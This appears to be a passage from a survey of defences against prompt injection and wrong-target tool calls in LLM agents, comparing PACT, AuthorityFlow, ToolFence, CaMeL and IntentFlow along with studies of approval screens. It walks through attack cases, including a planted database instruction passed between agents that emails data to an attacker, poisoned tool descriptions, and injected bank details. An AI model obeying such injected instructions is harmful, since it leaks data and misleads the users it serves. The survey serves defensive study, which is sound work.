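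"Latest" may also be ambiguous, since Ana could mean the invoice with the most recent date or the one that arrived most recently. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* treats an action as misaligned if it fits only one of several plausible readings, even when every value has a good source. The assistant should probably ask Ana which one she means.

Even a value from a permitted source may not be the one the requester authorised. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* covers this case.

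### When the requester is another agent

PACT, AuthorityFlow and ToolFence all trust the text of the request. When one agent hands work to another, the first agent writes that text, which may contain material from outside.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with three agents that each ran CaMeL. A user asked the first agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The second agent read the applicants from a database, which also contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first agent then sent the third agent the message "Send this summary to Julie", followed by the resulting summary. The third agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so it sent the Slack message to Julie and then emailed the data to the attacker.

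PACT would have the same problem if the third agent's runtime labelled the whole message USER, because the attacker's address would then be trusted enough to use as a recipient. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* proposes sending the instruction and the data separately, with the data's labels included. In its multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the separate channels. Most of those attacks failed even without the new protocol, but the demonstration shows that an attack designed for the gap between two agents can succeed.

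### Why the rates don't form a ranking

PACT and ToolFence both report an attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo, and AuthorityFlow reports 9.03% on its own cases. This doesn't make AuthorityFlow the weakest of the three, because the experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | PACT | AuthorityFlow | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides which sources may fill an argument | The tool's contract | A model, for each request | A model, for each request, before the agent starts |
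| Attacks in the main test | 27 attacker goals | 144 cases | 629 cases, with six wordings of the injection |
| What the attacks change | Usually the action | Only argument values | In most cases, the action |
| Agent model for the figures below | Qwen-max, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3-max |
| Attack success, without → with the defence | 3.7–11.1% → 0% | 93.06% → 9.03% | 21.2% → 0% |
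| Ordinary tasks completed, without → with the defence | 46.4–59.8% → 38.1–46.4% | 90.28% → 82.64% | 66.3% → 64.3% |

AuthorityFlow started from attacks that nearly always worked, while PACT started from attacks that nearly always failed. Nobody has tested PACT on the 144 poisoned values, so it might do better or worse than 9.03%.

CaMeL appears in all three papers, but its results vary too much to provide a common measure. Compared with the undefended agent, it lowered benign utility by about 23 percentage points in ToolFence's test, about 47 in AuthorityFlow's, and between 9 and 31 in PACT's, depending on the model. One reason for such differences, according to Peters-Gill and colleagues, whose own tests used no security policies, is that the results depend on which policies the researchers switch on.

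*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) concludes that nobody can rank two defences against injection without rerunning both, even when the papers give their measures the same name. The researchers in all three papers also tested their own designs, and Wang and colleagues wrote the test cases as well.

Most of these tests used weaker attacks than a company should expect, because the attack text was fixed in advance and didn't adapt to the defence. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates new injections for each defence, and finds that most defences that stop the fixed texts let through a substantial share of the new ones. New wording can mislead the language models that infer sources in PACT, check evidence in AuthorityFlow and approve new rules in ToolFence, though it can't change a comparison of trust levels.

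## What if the source is trusted but the value is not what the requester asked for?

Suppose Ana types, "Send invoice 1041 to my manager." Her manager is Ruth, but the assistant searches the company directory and picks `legal-team@company.example`. No letter or web page influenced that choice. A check on the source can pass because the address is real and comes from an internal system, and a check on Ana's rights can pass because she may write to any colleague. But Ana didn't choose this address, and the invoice goes to the wrong people.

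*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, calls such a value *trusted-but-unauthorized*. "Unauthorized" means that the request didn't ask for the value, not that Ana lacks a permission. The directory may still list her former manager, an old email thread may name someone who has changed jobs, or an insider may have planted a misleading document. The model may also pick the wrong entry.

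A rule about sources can't distinguish Ruth's address from the legal team's, because both come from the directory. PACT would block both by default, and would allow both if the company lowered the minimum trust level so that the directory could supply recipients. *ToolFence* has the same gap if its rule lets the recipient come from a directory search.

### Comparing the value with the request

Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane built IntentFlow, a program that runs between the model and its tools and compares each proposed value with what the user asked for. It would handle Ana's request like this:

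1. A separate language model, GPT-4o mini in the prototype, turns her sentence into an *intent contract*. This is a short structured list of the action and the expected recipient, file path, date and so on.
2. IntentFlow looks up "my manager" in an *alias directory*, a table that maps such phrases to addresses, and finds `ruth@company.example`.
3. The assistant's own model proposes an email to `legal-team@company.example`.
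4. IntentFlow normalises this address and searches for its source.
5. It compares the address with the contract, finds a mismatch and blocks the call.

The test for each argument has two parts. A value v is safe for an argument a only if

IntentAuthorizes(v, a, I) ∧ ProvenanceAllowed(v, role(a), P)

where I is the intent contract, P is the policy on sources and ∧ means "and". The legal team's address satisfies the policy on sources but not the contract. The test is looser for an email's subject and body, which may contain text from documents.

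For databases and web services, an *endpoint registry* serves the same purpose as the alias directory. It turns a name such as "the sales database" into a specific address and follows any redirects.

If every argument passes, IntentFlow computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the tool's name and its arguments. It computes the hash again just before the tool runs and refuses the call if the two hashes differ. This catches a recipient that somebody swaps after the check, as the code in SecureClaw does.

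The protection depends on the two tables, which the researchers wrote by hand. The alias directory had 15 entries with 77 phrases, and the registry had 11 endpoints with 46 names. "My manager" refers to a different person depending on the employee, so Ana's company would need an entry for each of its 400 staff. If Ana's entry still named her former manager, IntentFlow would block Ruth's address and allow her former manager's.

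IntentFlow also accepts an address that appears anywhere in the request. If Ana writes, "Send this to Ruth, not to `carla@company.example`," IntentFlow still accepts Carla's address. Even a fragment of an address counts as a match.

### Results with perfect contracts

The main benchmark has 200 attacked tasks and 200 harmless versions of them. The tasks use tools that send emails, create calendar events, write files and query databases. An attack succeeds if the call with the attacker's value runs. A second set has 50 ordinary tasks and 50 cases in which the wrong value comes from trusted internal material.

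| Check | Success rate of the 200 attacks | Trusted-but-unauthorized calls that ran | Ordinary tasks in the second set that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 50.5% | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Contract only | 37.0% | 2 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| CaMeL-style | 37.0% | 0 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| IntentFlow | 12.0% | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

The two calls that got past the contract-only check came from a labelling error, because the benchmark's own contracts listed the attacker's endpoint.

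The CaMeL-style check requires every value to appear word for word in the request. It rejected 16 ordinary tasks because the user had referred to a person (3 tasks) or an endpoint (13 tasks) by another name. The researchers wrote this check themselves to approximate CaMeL. The real CaMeL can look up an address in a directory and label the result, so the 16 rejections are weak evidence about it.

In the main benchmark, comparing values with the contract blocked, on its own, all 126 attacks on recipients, participants, file paths and endpoints. The check on sources blocked at most 16 more attacks, and rules about SQL stopped the 34 attacks on queries.

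The comparison also helps when a source is mislabeled. In 40 further attacks, a trusted document contained a block of outside text. The source check let all 40 through because it treated the whole document as trusted, while IntentFlow blocked them all.

IntentFlow wrongly blocked none of the 200 harmless versions in the main benchmark, but in a separate test where it had to resolve the names of endpoints, it allowed only 14 of 30 ordinary requests. A version that asked the user about unresolved cases allowed 28, assuming the user always answered correctly.

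These results come from easier conditions than a company would have:

- **Intent.** The benchmark supplied a correct contract for every task. The researchers also ran the main benchmark with contracts that GPT-4o mini wrote, and none of the 400 decisions changed. They take this to mean that the tasks don't test the writing of contracts, not that the contracts were accurate.
- **Roles.** A hand-written table told IntentFlow which arguments were authority-bearing. When it had to infer this for 150 arguments from six outside connectors, it missed 25.9% of the authority-bearing ones. A missed argument skips the strict check.
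- **Sources.** The main benchmark also told IntentFlow which documents contained an injection.
- **Tasks.** A template generated the main set. Two further versions of the set gave the same 12.0%, but the generator always produces the same number of attacks on content, which are the ones that succeed.
- **Rivals.** Besides CaMeL, the researchers approximated three other defences in code without their language models, and they make no claim about how IntentFlow ranks against the originals.

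The researchers also ran 110 attacked tasks in which GPT-4o mini chose the calls. The model proposed a corrupted call in 17 of them, and IntentFlow blocked all 17. This run still used correct contracts and injection labels, so nobody has yet tested the system with everything inferred.

### When two people fit the request

Ana has one manager, but she knows two people called Maria, so a contract that says "Maria" doesn't identify a recipient. The runtime has to determine which Maria she means before it can compare addresses.

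*Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) proposes a rule for such lookups. The system first removes the candidates that the user has no right to see. If one remains, the system may accept it. If several remain, it asks the user, and if none remain, it stops. This keeps the system from guessing between candidates the user can see, but a single remaining match can still be wrong. Suppose two invoices fit Ana's description and she may read only one of them. The system would accept that invoice without asking her, even if she meant the other.

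*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) recommends wording the question to show how the candidates differ. Ana can answer "Maria Novak in legal or Maria Lopez in sales?" at once, whereas "Which Maria?" leaves her to work out who the candidates are. The system should also record why it chose a candidate, for instance because her name appears in the same email thread.

An agent can instead teach itself to guess. *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrote itself a guideline after an email failed. Under the guideline, if several contacts match a name, the agent picks the best one by exact name, city or most recent contact, and asks only if the match remains ambiguous. An outsider can influence the last criterion. A supplier called Maria who wrote to Ana this morning would become the most recent contact.

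### What the confirmation should show

If the runtime asks Ana to approve a call, the screen has to show where the call will go. The model's own description is no use for this, because a model that has confused the legal team with Ana's manager will describe the recipient as her manager. For the misdirected email, the screen could show any of these:

| What the screen uses | What Ana reads |
|---|---|
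| The model's description | "Send the invoice to your manager?" |
| The exact argument | "Send to `legal-team@company.example`?" |
| The resolved target | "You asked to send invoice 1041 to your manager. This email will go to Legal Team, a mailing list with 14 members." |

The last version needs the runtime to supply Ana's original words, the attachment and the members of the list. It should show a file's path after following any links, and a web request's address after any redirects. The screen still can't show where an outside mailbox forwards its mail.

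*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in production show a raw command on one line, and that some show "Allow this action?" with no context.

### Do people notice a wrong target?

In IntentFlow's test of the 50 trusted-but-unauthorized values, the version that asks the user would have asked about 40 of them. IntentFlow counts all 40 as blocked, but the test included no real users, so the result depends on people noticing the wrong address.

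The closest evidence comes from online banking. Some banks text customers the amount, the destination account and a code, and the customer enters the code to approve the payment. If malware has changed the account number, the customer can spot the change in the message. *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) examined this kind of approval, and *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) summarises the results of the earlier experiment. The attack succeeded in about 21% of cases when half the digits had changed, and in 61% when only one digit in eight had changed.

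If Ana's colleagues missed wrong addresses as often as the bank's users missed the half-changed numbers, about 8 of the 40 calls would go through. Names are probably easier to check than digits, but only if the employee knows the right address. Alzomai and colleagues suggest having software compare the numbers, because people can't reliably compare long strings. IntentFlow's comparison with the contract follows the same idea, so Ana has to answer only the questions that no one else can, such as which Maria she meant.

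Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested approval screens for agents. They split 80 volunteers into four groups, each with a different screen, and every volunteer judged six legitimate calls and six that broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Forbidden calls approved | Legitimate calls approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
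| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the call's effect in one statement linked to the evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Showing the exact arguments helped, but volunteers who saw them still approved more than two fifths of the forbidden calls. Even with the best screen, volunteers approved 7 of the 40 calls whose violation was visible in the call itself, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient. The gap between the last two screens could be due to chance, since each group had only 20 people. Half of the calls were forbidden, so the volunteers had more reason to be suspicious than an employee who sees one bad call a month.

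People who don't expect an attack notice far less. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did ordinary jobs, such as choosing a candidate or answering emails, with an agent under an attacker's influence. When asked afterwards whether anything had seemed unusual, 8.6% of those who got a warning at the start said yes or were unsure. The figure was 20.0% with a reminder beside every answer and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the work. These figures cover many kinds of deception, including biased advice and inflated prices, so they don't show how many people would miss a wrong recipient on a confirmation screen. The paper also gives inconsistent sizes for the three groups, which makes the differences between the warnings less certain.

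People's reports of what they check are a poor guide to what they will approve. In *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, Qin and Duan (2026) surveyed 50 cryptocurrency wallet users, and 71% reported checking the recipient's address before approving a transaction. In a separate test with 30 people, 40% were willing to sign a phishing request. A display that explained each request in plain language improved accuracy in a later test with 128 people, which supports showing the effect of a call as well as its raw values.

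### How often to ask

People stop reading approval prompts when they see them too often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

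Asking once at the end isn't enough either. Seven of the eight participants in a study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025) were dissatisfied with agents that asked only at the end. For an email, asking at the end is also too late, because Ana can't take back a sent message.

Ana's company could ask only when a name has several matches, when the recipient is new, or when the address differs from the one in the contract. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found no product that adjusts its questions to the risk of the call, so there is little experience of how well this works.

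### The right recipient and harmful content

Suppose the assistant sends the email to Ruth with the correct invoice, but a line in Hartley's letter has led it to add, "Hartley's bank details have changed," followed by the attacker's account number. Ruth is more likely to believe this because the message comes from Ana.

All 24 successful attacks in IntentFlow's main test were of this kind. They changed the subject of an email, the description of a calendar event or the text of a file. IntentFlow stopped none of the attacks on those three fields, which it places outside its security goal. A ban on outside text in these fields would also block Ana's summary of Hartley's price page.

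The content can also be true but forbidden. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who lets an agent send an outside auditor "summary totals only". An injected instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, which it then sends to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and the filename doesn't show that the file contains raw rows.

Their monitor records which files went into each new file and checks that history against the user's restriction before the email goes out. In tests with two small open models, blocking the calls it flagged reduced forbidden effects from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other. Each model completed four fewer ordinary tasks out of 120. This works only if the user has stated the restriction and the record is complete. It offers little protection against the false bank details,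 because a quotation Ana wanted and a sentence the attacker planted can come from the same letter.

### The wrong tool with permitted values

Ana asks the assistant to archive invoice 1041, and the model calls `delete_invoice(1041)`. She typed the number herself, she is allowed to delete her own invoices, and the number matches the contract, so a check on argument values finds nothing wrong. Under the intersection rule, a task scope that excludes deletion would stop the call.

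IntentFlow's contract records the requested action, but the paper leaves attacks on the choice of tool out of scope. A check that only compared the requested action with the tool stopped none of the paper's 200 attacks, which means every attack used the tool the user wanted. The results therefore don't show how IntentFlow would handle a wrong tool.

An attacker can also act through a tool's description, which the model reads when it plans. In one scenario that Li and colleagues tested, a poisoned description led a travel agent to inflate a competitor's price. The user saw an ordinary recommendation for another company.

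*Intent Contracts* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) takes the choice of tool away from the planning model. Instead, that model submits a goal, a word-for-word quotation from the user and the limits of the step. Code validates this contract, and a smaller trusted model checks it against the user's words and writes the tool call itself. In tests where the planning model added unrequested work, the system completed the user's task in 27 of 30 runs, compared with 16 when a reviewer could see the user's intent but could only accept or refuse whole commands. In one set of runs, however, every set-up that changed any data hit a wrong target 40–49% of the time. A trusted model that writes the call also has to work out which object the user meant.
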